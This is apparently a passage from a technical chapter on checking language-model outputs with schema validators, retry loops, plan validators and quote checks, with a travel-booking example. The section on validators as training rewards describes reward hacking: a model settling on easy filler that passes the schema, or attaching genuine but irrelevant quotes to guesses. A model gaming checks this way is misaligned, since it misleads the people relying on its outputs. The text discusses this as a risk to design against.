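Verma's study shows how much depends on the content of the message. It covers nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and 3,997 attempts, in which the models identified the entities in a question, gathered facts and wrote an answer. The schema was only in the prompt, and no mask constrained the output. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures.

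All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed because it wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code block, although the prompt told it not to. After an error message, 240 passed on the second attempt, and 451 passed in the end. The study didn't include retries without a message, so we can't measure the message's effect, but Haiku would probably have kept making a mistake it had made in all 475 first attempts.

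In the other 24 cases, Haiku used up all four attempts. The text inside the code block also exceeded a length limit, but the parser stopped at the block's opening marks and reported only that the JSON was invalid. In 23 of these cases, the length problem appeared only in the last of the three error messages, and the same field was too long every time.

Parsing errors often hid other errors in the same record. When Verma removed the code-block wrapper from all 681 wrapped outputs, only 48.0% passed. Of the 1,101 error messages that the loop sent, 354 named a parsing error while the record inside also broke another rule. To avoid this, Verma recommends that the program remove the wrapper first and report whatever errors remain, but hasn't tested whether this reduces the number of retries.

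Sometimes an output fails because the validator's rule is too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed most often because its text ran slightly over a limit, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma raised the limits and checked the same outputs again, all 18 that had failed this way passed. A GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter. The identifier matched the address well, and a retry could only make the match worse, with something like `building_888_7th_avenue`. A developer who reads the rejected outputs before adding retries can find rules like these and change them.

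### Six libraries and one model

Developers often let a library handle the retry loop. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with five Python libraries and with the provider's plain SDK. The model extracted data from invoices and complaints, wrote database queries, summarized reports, answered policy questions and routed support requests. Of the 5,400 results, 68.4% fitted the schema, and the average quality score was 0.638 out of 1.

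| Implementation | Schema-valid | Quality, all results | Quality, valid results (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PydanticAI | 100% | 0.935 | 0.94 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 0.940 | 0.94 |
| DSPy | 99.8% | 0.911 | 0.91 |
| Plain software kit | 38.8% | 0.367 | 0.95 |
| Agno | 38.8% | 0.365 | 0.94 |
| CrewAI | 32.8% | 0.308 | 0.94 |

The last column is again the overall score divided by the share of valid results, assuming invalid ones score zero. The six figures are almost the same, so the choice of library, like schema enforcement, mainly changed how many records were usable.

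The low validity rates are at least as likely to come from a fault in the main test's set-up as from a weakness of the kit. The plain kit scored exactly 33.3% on three of the five tasks, and each item ran three times, so perhaps one run in three worked for every item. In a smaller test by the same team, the plain kit passed every time. The table is therefore a poor basis for choosing a library.

The smaller test also measured retries, on 25 examples per implementation. Allowing retries raised the average number of calls from 1.0 to 1.6 for DSPy and Agno and to 2.2 for CrewAI, but validity stayed at 80% for DSPy and Agno and 60% for CrewAI. These averages imply that each failing example failed on all four calls. If the attempts had been independent, validity would have risen above 97% for all three. The failures probably came from how the library passed the schema to the model, which retrying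 would not change.

Of the 3,691 valid results in the main test, 1,290 (35%) scored below 0.99, the study's threshold for flagging a possible error. The rate varied widely by task. Only 9 of 737 summaries were flagged, compared with 642 of 1,194 extracted records and 370 of 609 policy answers. One wrong field is enough to flag a result, and nobody has reviewed the flags by hand, so 35% is an upper estimate of the share of valid results that contained an error the scoring program could detect.

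### Correcting only from known values

A program can avoid some of the risks of retrying by limiting where a correction may come from. *CLAIRE* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) does this for administrative forms in healthcare, such as requests for an insurer's approval. Its system fills in a form, validates it, and corrects an error only if it can reformat the existing value or find an explicit replacement in the patient's record. For example, it may reformat a doctor's ten-digit identification number, but it may not invent one. The system then validates the form again. If an error remains, it blocks the form and passes it to staff.

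Keerthana and Gupta tested the system on synthetic records, half of them clean and half from a set with inserted errors such as reversed dates and malformed identifiers. With the validator, the system completed every form correctly. Without it, the system still completed all the clean forms correctly, but only half of the forms from the set with errors. In a further simulation, they removed some of the replacement values from the records, and the system blocked 31.4% of the forms, including every one it couldn't safely complete.

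The perfect score is weak evidence about language models because, in the main test, fixed rules filled in and corrected the forms, and the model's output did not determine any action. The records with errors were also stored with the correct values, which real records often lack. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B matched the values to the fields itself. On the records with errors, it completed 48% of forms correctly with the schema and repeated rounds, and 90% when it also received the replacement values. Qwen2.5-7B completed 84% with or without them.

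The travel desk could use the same rule. The program can recalculate a rejected total from the catalogue. But if the email doesn't give the number of guests, neither the program nor a retry can supply it, so somebody has to ask the customer.

### Validators as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A validator is a convenient scorer because it is fast, consistent and needs no answer key. It can also give partial credit. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores an output by the share of its tokens that are correct under the schema, so a record with one error near the end still gets most of the reward.

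The selection effect appears here too. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If p(x) is the original probability of output x, r(x) its reward and b the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model has

```
trained(x) is proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x) / b)
```

Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid record and 0 for an invalid one. Training then multiplies the probability of every valid record by the same factor, before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier example, with v = 0.7 and c = 0.5, a factor of 10 raises validity to 95.9%. The share of correct records rises from 50% to 68.5% and the share of wrong but valid ones from 20% to 27.4%, so accuracy among valid records stays at 71.4%.

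Actual training may do worse than this. If the penalty is weak, any habit that produces valid records earns the full reward, and the model may settle on the easiest one. A booking that always has `false` for step-free access and "#" as its evidence scores as well as a careful one. A reward for quotations that occur in the email would have a similar weakness, because quotations unrelated to the booking would also earn it. Optimizing a measurable substitute can improve the substitute while the property it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

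*RL-Struct* (2025) removed the parts of a reward one at a time to test their effects. The model made many more syntax errors without the reward for valid JSON and left out required fields without the reward for structure. Each reward improved the property it measured, which is a good reason to include a reward for content as well.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that rewards for form can't distinguish text based on the prompt from generic filler that passes the schema, so it adds a second model as a judge, instructed to ignore the formatting and score only the content. *SO-Bench* instead calculates the share of fields that match an answer key and multiplies it by 0.8 if the record doesn't fit the schema. A parseable record with every field right but a schema error therefore scores 0.8, more than the 0.5 given to a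 valid record with half its fields right.

In *SCOPE and SCION*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained SCION-RL, a version of Qwen3-8B, without an expensive answer key. The model read a collection of texts and wrote a schema for the kinds of facts in them, for example that a person can work for an organization. Fixed checks on each output determined the reward: 25% was for valid JSON, 25% for consistent structure, 20% for using only items from a list of candidates found in the texts, 20% for citing evidence for those items, and 10% for keeping the schema compact.

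Hu and colleagues then compared the model's schemas with answer keys not used in its training. The table shows the results on eight collections. The last column shows how closely the schemas matched the answer keys, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Valid JSON | Match with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.7% | 0.896 |
| After training on example outputs | 92.3% | 0.921 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 0.952 |

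Content improved more than validity, so this model learned more than how to produce valid JSON. Across all 24 collections, SCION-RL also matched the answer keys better than the same pipeline with the much larger GPT-5.2 Chat (0.823 versus 0.789). This is probably because half of the checks' weight was on candidates, evidence and compactness, which are harder to satisfy with filler than a list of field names is.

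Hu and colleagues also retrained the model five times, leaving out one part of the reward each time. The match fell to between 0.841 and 0.891, with the largest drop when they removed the reward for consistent structure. If these runs used the same eight collections, all five did worse than the untrained model, which would make the method very sensitive to the mix of rewards. The paper gives the five scores to four decimal places, yet they differ by exact multiples of 0.01, which is odd for separate training runs. The experiment needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it to choose the parts of a reward.

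## Feasibility checks against rules, catalogues and simulators

Retry loops and training push a model towards outputs that pass its validator, and most of the rules described so far concern the form of the output. Feasibility checks add rules about the world, such as whether a hotel exists or whether one step of a plan makes the next one possible. The four main kinds, from least to most expressive, are rules relating one field to another, lookups in reference data, constraint solvers, and plan validators that simulate every action.

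### Rules and lookups

A rule between fields needs only the record itself. A lookup also needs a table of facts, such as the travel desk's catalogue. Together they cover most of what could make the hotel booking impossible:

| Check | Source of the facts | 14 to 17 May | 15 to 18 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-out follows check-in | The record | Passes | Passes |
| H12 exists | The catalogue | Passes | Passes |
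| H12 has a double room free every night | The availability table | Passes | Passes |
| 3 nights × £180 = £540 | The record and the catalogue | Passes | Passes |
| £540 is within £600 | The record and the customer's limit | Passes | Passes |

Each check takes a line or two of ordinary code. These checks would reject the swapped dates, the invented hotel H99 and the £450 total from earlier sections. A similar lookup would have stopped the OrderBench agents from accepting an order for a burger with pineapple.

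The last column shows what the checks miss. Suppose the model misreads the email and writes 15 to 18 May, and H12 has a room on those nights too. The booking passes every rule because the stay is still three nights at the same price, but the customer arrives on the 14th and has no room that night.

Adding more rules about hotels and calendars would not help, because another customer might want exactly this booking, and any such rule that rejected it here would reject that customer's booking too. The record is wrong only because it doesn't match the email, and none of these checks compares the dates with the email. The last check has a similar weakness. If the program that extracts the £600 limit from the email misreads it as £6,000, almost any hotel in Leeds passes.

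### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver can leave some values open and search for a combination that satisfies all the rules, or prove that there isn't one. Suppose H12 has a double room on only two of the three nights, while another Leeds hotel, H31, is free throughout at £210 a night. If the guests spend a nights at H12 and b nights at H31, the stay must satisfy

```
a + b = 3        a ≤ 2        180a + 210b ≤ 600
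```

The solver finds a = 2 and b = 1, which costs £570. If the customer's limit were £560, it would report that no solution exists, because even the cheapest permitted split costs £570. In a retry loop, a validator that tests only finished records would keep rejecting the model's attempts without showing that none could pass. With the solver's answer, the travel desk would know to ask the customer for another £10.

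However, the solver applies only the rules it is given. Nobody wrote a rule about changing hotels mid-stay, so its plan includes a move that many customers would refuse.

### Checking a plan's structure

Agents often return a plan instead of a record, and a validator can check a plan's structure without knowing what its steps do. The validator in *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) tests whether the steps of an industrial maintenance plan have consecutive numbers, whether each step depends only on earlier ones, and whether each assigned agent is on an approved list. With this validator in a retry loop, the share of plans that passed rose from 69.5% to 100% for one model, but only from 2.1% to 17.0% for another.

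A plan with a correct structure can still fail at its task. Ozaki and Patel say their validator's verdict covers only whether a plan can be executed, not whether it will succeed. On 261 maintenance scenarios, the full system, which also stops early once it seems to have an answer, accomplished about 71% of its tasks, compared with 64% for the original pipeline.

### Simulating each action

A stronger plan validator simulates the actions. It needs a model of the domain, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes the two parts of a PDDL specification. The domain file defines the types of object, the relationships between them and the available actions. The task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold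 before the action is taken, and effects, which change the state.

Suppose the travel desk lets an agent carry out the booking with a three-action plan:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold a double room at H12 | A double room is free on all three nights | The room is on hold |
| 2. Charge £540 | The room is on hold, and £540 is within the limit | The stay is paid for |
| 3. Confirm the booking | The room is on hold, and the stay is paid for | The booking is confirmed |

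The goal is a confirmed booking. The validator runs the plan like this:

```
state = initial state
for each action in the plan:
    if a precondition is false in state: reject
    apply the action's effects to state
if the goal is true in state: accept
otherwise: reject
```

At the start, H12 has a free room and nothing is on hold, paid for or confirmed. The first action's precondition is true, so the validator marks the room as on hold. The second action is now possible, so the validator marks the stay as paid for, which makes the third action possible. After the third action, the goal is true and the validator accepts the plan.

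If the agent tries to charge the customer first, the validator rejects the plan at that step because no room is on hold. If the agent leaves out the confirmation, both remaining actions are possible but the goal is still false at the end. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if every action is possible in the state where it occurs, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. The paper checks plans with VAL, a standard validator that reports the first failing step and its unsatisfied preconditions.

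A specification can also restrict the states that a plan passes through. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds such constraints to planning puzzles. In one puzzle, an agent must reach a red ball, which takes four actions. The shortest plan grows to 14 actions when three constraints are added, including that a green door must stay locked throughout and that a purple box must later be in the top-right room. OpenAI's o3 had the agent pick up the box while facing away from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the agent put the box down while facing a door, where there was no empty space. DeepSeek's R1 did not meet the requirement to move the box to the top-right room. The validator rejected all three plans, although they look reasonable when read quickly.

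Before validation, the program replaces any action that doesn't match the required format with the most similarly spelt action in the domain. This is a fair way to ignore typing errors when grading a puzzle, but it would be risky outside a benchmark. A travel desk that did the same with hotel codes could turn a request for the non-existent H13 into a valid booking at H12.

### What soundness and completeness cover

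A plan validator is sound if it accepts only plans that are valid in its model of the domain, and complete if it accepts all such plans. A correct implementation of the loop above is both, because it tests exactly the conditions in the definition of a valid plan. A planner, which is a program that searches for plans, is sound if it produces only valid plans and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

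All these guarantees are relative to the model of the domain, so the three-action plan could pass validation and the booking could still fail in at least three ways.

A feasibility check may miss a conflict because a rule is missing. For example, H12 locks its front door at eleven, and the customer's train arrives at half past. The domain model doesn't include arrival times, so no precondition fails.

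The validator's data may be out of date. If the travel desk copies H12's availability at midnight and the hotel sells its last double room at nine in the morning, the validator still finds a free room at ten. Looking up the room again just before the first action would leave less time for it to sell, but only a hold in the hotel's own system rules that out.

A validator's model of an action may be wrong. In the table above, a hold lasts until somebody confirms the booking. But if the hotel releases held rooms after twenty minutes and the payment takes half an hour, the customer pays for a room that someone else may already have taken. The validator would accept this plan even if its rules and room data were complete and current, because its description of what "hold" does is false.

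When behaviour is too complicated for PDDL, a simulator written in ordinary code can replace the list of preconditions and effects, but it can be wrong about the world in the same ways. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend measuring a simulator's error against real outcomes before using it to judge a model. They treat a validator as a reference only for the property it encodes. For example, a validator can establish whether a robot's plan is valid, but only carrying out the plan shows whether the robot succeeds.

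### The errors that remain

The effect of an imperfect check depends on three rates. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, d the share of those errors that it catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. The share of accepted outputs that are still wrong is

```
e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]
```

The numerator counts wrong outputs that get through, and the denominator counts all outputs that get through. Suppose there are 1,000 bookings, with e = 0.2, d = 0.6 and f = 0.02. Of the 200 wrong bookings, the check catches 120 and misses 80. Of the 800 good ones, it rejects 16 and accepts 784. The travel desk therefore accepts 864 bookings, and 80 of them (9.3%) are wrong. This is the odds formula for retry loops, written in terms of errors.

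Catching more errors lowers the remaining error rate far more here than avoiding false alarms does. Raising d to 0.9 cuts the rate to 2.5%. Raising f to 0.10 changes it only from 9.3% to 10.0%, although staff then have to deal with 80 wrongly rejected bookings, up from 16.

The value of d also depends on which mistakes the model makes. Suppose a new model makes half as many of the errors that the check can catch but just as many of the others, such as the shift to 15 May. Its error rate before the check falls from 20% to 14%, but the rate among accepted bookings falls only from 9.3% to 8.7%. Estimating d requires examining a sample of accepted bookings by hand, because the number of rejected records leaves out the errors that the check missed.

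Samani and Atkeson review an experiment by Valmeekam and others in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 45 of them invalid. It accepted 38 of the invalid plans and rejected one valid plan, so it rejected 16% of the invalid plans (d = 0.16) and 2% of the valid ones (f = 0.02). Removing the plans it rejected lowered the share of invalid plans from 45% to 41%. A symbolic validator would have caught all 45, because each broke a rule that such a validator tests.

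### A test of planning agents

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used VAL to test how well language models plan on their own. The models received 50 tasks in plain English, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages, and placing hospital patients in suitable beds. Each task had an underlying PDDL model that was not shown to the language models. Ten tasks have no valid plan. For the other 40, the shortest valid plans range from 2 to 63 actions, although the paper's conclusion gives the range as 2 to 30.

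The study covers four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), six ways of prompting and three kinds of agent. In the offline setting, the model wrote a complete plan. In the online setting, it carried out one action at a time and could inspect the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt.

| Measure | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks solved, best configuration | 77.5% | 40.0% |
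| Failures on solvable tasks caused by an ignored precondition | 89% | 84% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised, all configurations | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

Ignored preconditions, which a plan validator catches, were by far the main cause of failure. With every prompting method, 46% to 64% of offline plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action. Only 2.5% to 9% were executable but missed the goal, though such plans were more common in some of the weaker configurations. With direct prompting, for example, 45% of Flash-Lite's plans were executable but only 25% reached the goal.

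The online result is surprising because an online agent could have written a complete plan first, as in the offline setting, and then carried it out. Instead, the agents committed to actions one at a time and checked the state before only 7.3% of them. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each proposed action, didn't reduce the number of impossible actions. It mainly used up the agents' limited calls, so 15% of attempts on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

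Failing to recognise unsolvable tasks may be the more serious weakness for a travel desk. The models gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts, but they tried to solve nine in ten of the unsolvable ones. A validator would reject those plans one by one, but showing that the customer's request was impossible would require a solver or a complete planner.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods were designed for such models. Their results therefore support checking an action with a validator before executing it, but are weak evidence about how well current models plan.

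### The case for generating and verifying

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models can't reliably plan or check plans, but are good at suggesting candidates for external validators to check. In one of their earlier tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. On a graph-colouring problem, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own solutions than with no check, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

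Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness with a program such as VAL. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and preference, and may be language models. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt, and the loop returns a plan only when all hard critics accept it. People help write the domain model once and clarify each problem at the start, but don't guide individual attempts.

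In this design, the hard critics guarantee soundness however poor the model is, but completeness depends on the model because the critics can only choose among the plans it proposes. With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of delivery problems. When the actions and objects were given misleading names, it solved only about 10% because it rarely proposed a plausible plan, though the plans it did return were still valid.

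On a travel-planning benchmark, Kambhampati and colleagues turned constraints such as the customer's budget into critics, which raised success rates to about six times the baseline. The best earlier method with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 0.7% of requests, so a sixfold gain still leaves the great majority without an acceptable plan.

*Verbalized Algorithms* (2025), which proposes a different way to combine models with classical algorithms, raises three objections to LLM-Modulo. One is that informal tasks, such as those involving emotion or ethics, may have no symbolic verifier. Another is that a verifier can test only what its formal language can express. Both objections are correct, but they limit which tasks the method suits more than they weaken it on those tasks. For example, the travel desk can verify that a hotel is available and within budget, even though it can't write a PDDL precondition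 for "somewhere nice for our anniversary".

Later results undermine the claim in the paper's title. Corrêa and colleagues gave models 360 new tasks, some requiring plans of more than 1,000 steps, and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner in the comparison, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152. The classical planners used a single processor core and typically took seconds, while the models needed far more computing power.

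These results weaken the argument that models cannot plan, but their plans still need checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks and the classical planner on 126. A sound planner returns no plan when it fails, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks finished, so only a validator can show which of its plans are valid.

The gain from formal planning tools also depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a PDDL-based method on four sets of planning problems. The method raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4, which did much worse on its own, reached 100% on three of the four sets with the method. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

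### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to write the domain model, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can draft it for an expert to correct. If nobody corrects the draft, the validator will apply the language model's errors to every output it checks.

Laws and policies are a hard case because they nest exceptions within exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, a study from July 2026, use an invented law on spacecraft crews. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, but anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. As a formula, a pilot meets the requirement if

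```
(500 hours and licence)  or  (age ≥ 60 and not orbital)  or  (1,000 hours)
```

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly judged 61 of 68 cases under this law. It got the other seven wrong again in all ten further attempts at each. It rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence every time, apparently because it treated the last exemption as depending on age. When a prompt told it to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but wrongly accepted 20 more.

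By April, the model offered under the same name got 67 of 68 answers right, with no announced change of version. GPT-5.4 had already got all 68 right in March. On 20 harder insurance cases, one of four model configurations made no mistakes, and the other three all failed the same case. The best models have therefore partly overcome this weakness, but scores can change without warning in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct to 60.

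The study measures how models apply rules, not how they translate them into code. But a model that misreads an exemption when applying a law could presumably also misread it when writing the formula. If it wrote the last part as "age ≥ 60 and 1,000 hours", the program would reject every experienced 59-year-old who has no licence.

Simpson and colleagues work on a commercial engine that uses a constraint solver to run rules written by a language model. It scored 100% on the spacecraft and insurance cases, but the answer key was the same set of rules it was running, so the score shows only that it runs rules faithfully. They acknowledge this, and guarantee that the engine executes the rules correctly, but not that the rules match the law.

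Their test on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, is more informative. A language model wrote the rules from each task's description, and a separate step used a model to extract the facts of each case. The system got 900 of 949 cases right, or 94.8%, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 answering directly. The other 49 answers were wrong even though the rules ran without error. On the six tasks the researchers picked at random, the advantage over Opus was small enough to be due to chance.

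A translation step can even make a good judge worse. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, by Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 turned each English plan into a formal model and a statement that the goal is eventually reached. A model checker then judged the plan by searching for a sequence of states that violates the statement. GPT-5 could also judge each plan directly.

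| Method | Accuracy | Share of accepted plans that were valid | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the model checker | 95.9% | 99.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 judging directly | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with the model checker | 52.1% | 59.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o judging directly | 80.4% | 97.0% | 0% |

The accuracy figures exclude plans that received no verdict because their translations contained errors the checker couldn't parse. Most of GPT-5's errors with the checker were rejections of valid plans, which are usually less dangerous than acceptances of bad ones. But Ramani and colleagues also found formal models that passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan meant, in which case the proof is correct but applies to a plan that differs from the original.

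Tests with known answers are probably the best way to catch badly translated rules. Simpson and colleagues have experts write cases with expected outcomes, including awkward combinations of exceptions, and run them all whenever the rules change. The case of the 59-year-old pilot would expose the mistaken formula, but the tests would miss any mistake that no case covers.

### Validators that are prompted models

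Some programs described as validators contain no fixed rules. *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (Fadlallah, Mubrarak and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Feasibility Validator Agent" that reviews rules for checking a dataset before a program runs them. It assesses whether each rule's columns exist, whether the rule can run, and whether its thresholds are plausible. The agent is GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt and a temperature of zero, and the paper calls its judgements deterministic.

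A temperature of zero makes the model always choose its most likely token, but it doesn't make the verdict follow a rule. The model could still accept the same invalid rule every time. The verdict may not even be repeatable, since commercial services can give different answers to the same request at that setting, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note.

The word "simulator" can mislead in the same way. In *SPIN*, ordinary code validates the plan's structure, but the simulator that predicts each step's outcome and the critic that decides when to stop are both prompted models. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) uses one language model to criticise another's household plans in plain English and presents its lack of formal methods as an advantage. This makes the method easy to apply to tasks that nobody has formalised, but its verdicts are estimates.

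A judge that is the same model as the planner can also share the planner's blind spots, which makes it least reliable where the planner is most likely to be wrong. *VReAct* (2026) reports this problem from a pilot study in which judges based on an 8-billion-parameter model checked that model's own work. Repeatedly revising the judges' prompts did not solve it. In terms of the residual-error formula, d is lowest for the errors that the model makes most often.

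Many of these systems could leave some checks to ordinary code. A program can check exactly whether a column exists or a hotel code is in the catalogue, so using a prompted model instead only adds a chance of error. Whether a threshold is plausible is harder to write as a rule, so a model's opinion may be the best check available. Users can measure d and f on labelled examples, as Valmeekam and others did for GPT-4, before deciding how much to rely on the model.

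## Checking that a value is supported by its source

The feasibility checks accepted a booking for 15 to 18 May because none of them compared the dates with the customer's email. Evidence checks make that comparison. Ordinary code can do part of it, such as finding a quotation in the email. Deciding whether the quotation justifies the value usually takes judgement, and developers often leave that to another language model.

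### Six tests of evidence

The booking has a single `evidence_quote`, so a program can't tell which field the quotation should support. Suppose the travel desk changes the schema so that every value taken from an email comes with its own quotation and the identifier of that email. For step-free access, the model returns:

```json
"step_free_access": {
  "value": false,
  "source_id": "email-1",
  "quote": "two of us in Leeds"
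}
```

The travel desk could test this evidence in six ways:

| Test | What passing proves | Method | Result for `false` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The evidence field has content | The model wrote something | Schema | Passes |
| 2. The cited document exists | The travel desk has an email with this identifier | Lookup | Passes |
| 3. The quote occurs in the document | The email contains these words | String search | Passes |
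| 4. The value follows from the quote by a fixed rule | The rule turns this text into this value | Parser or calculation | No rule gives `false` |
| 5. The quote entails the claim | The email gives adequate reason to accept the value | Judgement | Fails |
| 6. The source is true | The customer's statement is correct | Investigation beyond the email | Nothing to investigate |

The record passes the first three tests, although the words "two of us in Leeds" have nothing to do with access. The field is required, so the model had to supply a value, and it attached a real quotation to its guess.

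The fourth test catches the error that every feasibility rule missed. A small parser can read "14 to 17 May", take the year from the date of the email and produce 2027-05-14 and 2027-05-17. If the model wrote 15 May, its date doesn't match the parser's and the validator rejects the record. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026), an economics meta-analysis prepared partly with language models, uses similar checks. Ordinary code recalculates every number the text gives about the dataset. Each estimate extracted from a paper must also cite a page of the original PDF. If it doesn't, the researchers extract it again or drop it. The page reference makes an estimate easy to look up, but it doesn't prove that the model read the right column.

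The fourth test is the last one that can be checked deterministically. Writing its rule takes some judgement, since people disagree about which day "next Friday" means, but once written, the rule always gives the same result. No such rule exists for deciding whether a quote in ordinary language entails a claim. "My mother uses a wheelchair" is a good reason to book a step-free room, even though it contains none of the words in the field's name. Strictly, a quote entails a claim if anyone who accepts the quote must also accept the claim. Most studies use a looser standard and count a claim as supported if a reader could reasonably infer it from the quote.

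The value `not_stated` is hard to check for a different reason. It is a claim about the whole email, so no quotation can support it. A program could search for "step", "lift" and "wheelchair", but it would miss "my father can't manage stairs".

### How a quote check works

A quote check performs the third test. Most of the rules below come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of answers to clinical questions:

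```
check(quote, source):
    if quote is empty: return "no quote"
    if quote occurs in source: return "exact" and its positions
    q = normalise(quote);  s = normalise(source)
    if q occurs in s: return "normalised" and its positions
    if q contains an ellipsis:
        split q there and drop fragments under 10 characters
        if at least 2 remain and occur in s in the same order:
            return "elided" and their positions
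    return "no match" and the most similar passage
```

Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the wording. It converts the text to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, collapses runs of spaces and line breaks into a single space, and removes list bullets, table markup and reference numbers. It also puts Unicode characters into a standard form. The choice of form matters because some turn 10² into 102.

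The positions, or offsets, show where the quote begins and ends. "Two of us in Leeds" occupies characters 24 to 42 of the email, counting from zero and excluding the last. A program can use the offsets to display the quote in its context and to detect when a short quote occurs more than once. The program should calculate them itself, because models sometimes give the wrong location. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) tested veterinary answers in which models had to state the lines each quotation came from. For DeepSeek V3.2, 77.0% of quotations appeared somewhere in the document, but only 71.4% appeared on the stated lines.

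Accepting near matches is riskier. "15 to 17 May" shares 11 of its 12 characters with "14 to 17 May", so a validator that accepts 90% similarity would accept a quotation with the wrong date. A near match can help a person see what the model may have meant, but it shouldn't count as a pass. Alternatively, the program can number the sentences of the email, have the model return a number, and copy the sentence with that number. The quotation is then always genuine, though it can still be irrelevant.

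Anthropic's citations feature could do part of this check. It returns references with character positions in the source document, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). However, as of October 2026, Anthropic's API rejects any request that combines citations with a JSON output schema, with a 400 error. The two conflict because the feature inserts citation blocks between pieces of the answer's text, while a JSON record must be one continuous text that follows the schema's grammar.

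The travel desk can instead add quotation fields to its schema and check the quotes itself. It could also make two requests, one for prose with citations and another to turn that prose into JSON. It would then have to check that the second request had not changed a value or attached a citation to the wrong field.

### What a genuine quote can hide

An exact quotation may leave out words that change its meaning. Suppose the customer writes "no more than £600 in total, or £700 if breakfast is included". A record based only on the first half rules out a £650 hotel with breakfast, which the customer would have accepted.

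A quotation can easily leave out a negation. If the customer writes "My mother will not need step-free access", the words "need step-free access" pass the exact test as evidence for `true`. The rule for ellipses makes this worse, because it accepts "My mother will … need step-free access", which reads like a complete sentence. Requiring whole sentences would catch both quotations, but it wouldn't help if the customer asked for step-free access in one sentence and withdrew the request in the next.

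A quotation can also support a different field from the one it accompanies. Suppose the model writes a `total_gbp` of 600 and quotes "no more than £600 in total". The quote is genuine, and a rule that extracts its number returns 600, so the record passes the fourth test as well. But £600 is the customer's limit, and the stay costs £540. To prevent this, the travel desk needs a separate rule for each field, such as one that takes the price only from the catalogue.

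Sources may conflict. If the customer sends a second email saying "Sorry, I meant 15 to 18 May", a quotation supports each pair of dates. A quote check examines only the passages the model quoted, so it misses the second email if the model quoted the first. A program could run its date parser on every message in the conversation and use the latest one that contains dates. That works here, but it may be wrong if the second email comes from a colleague who has confused two trips.

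### How often citations exist, match and support the claim

"Citation accuracy" can mean the share of cited sources that exist, the share of quotations that match their source, or the share of claims that the evidence supports. The table separates these rates for four studies. One of them, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), tested whether cited web links work. Each range runs from the worst model to the best.

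| Study | What the models cited | Source exists | Quotation matches | Evidence supports the claim |
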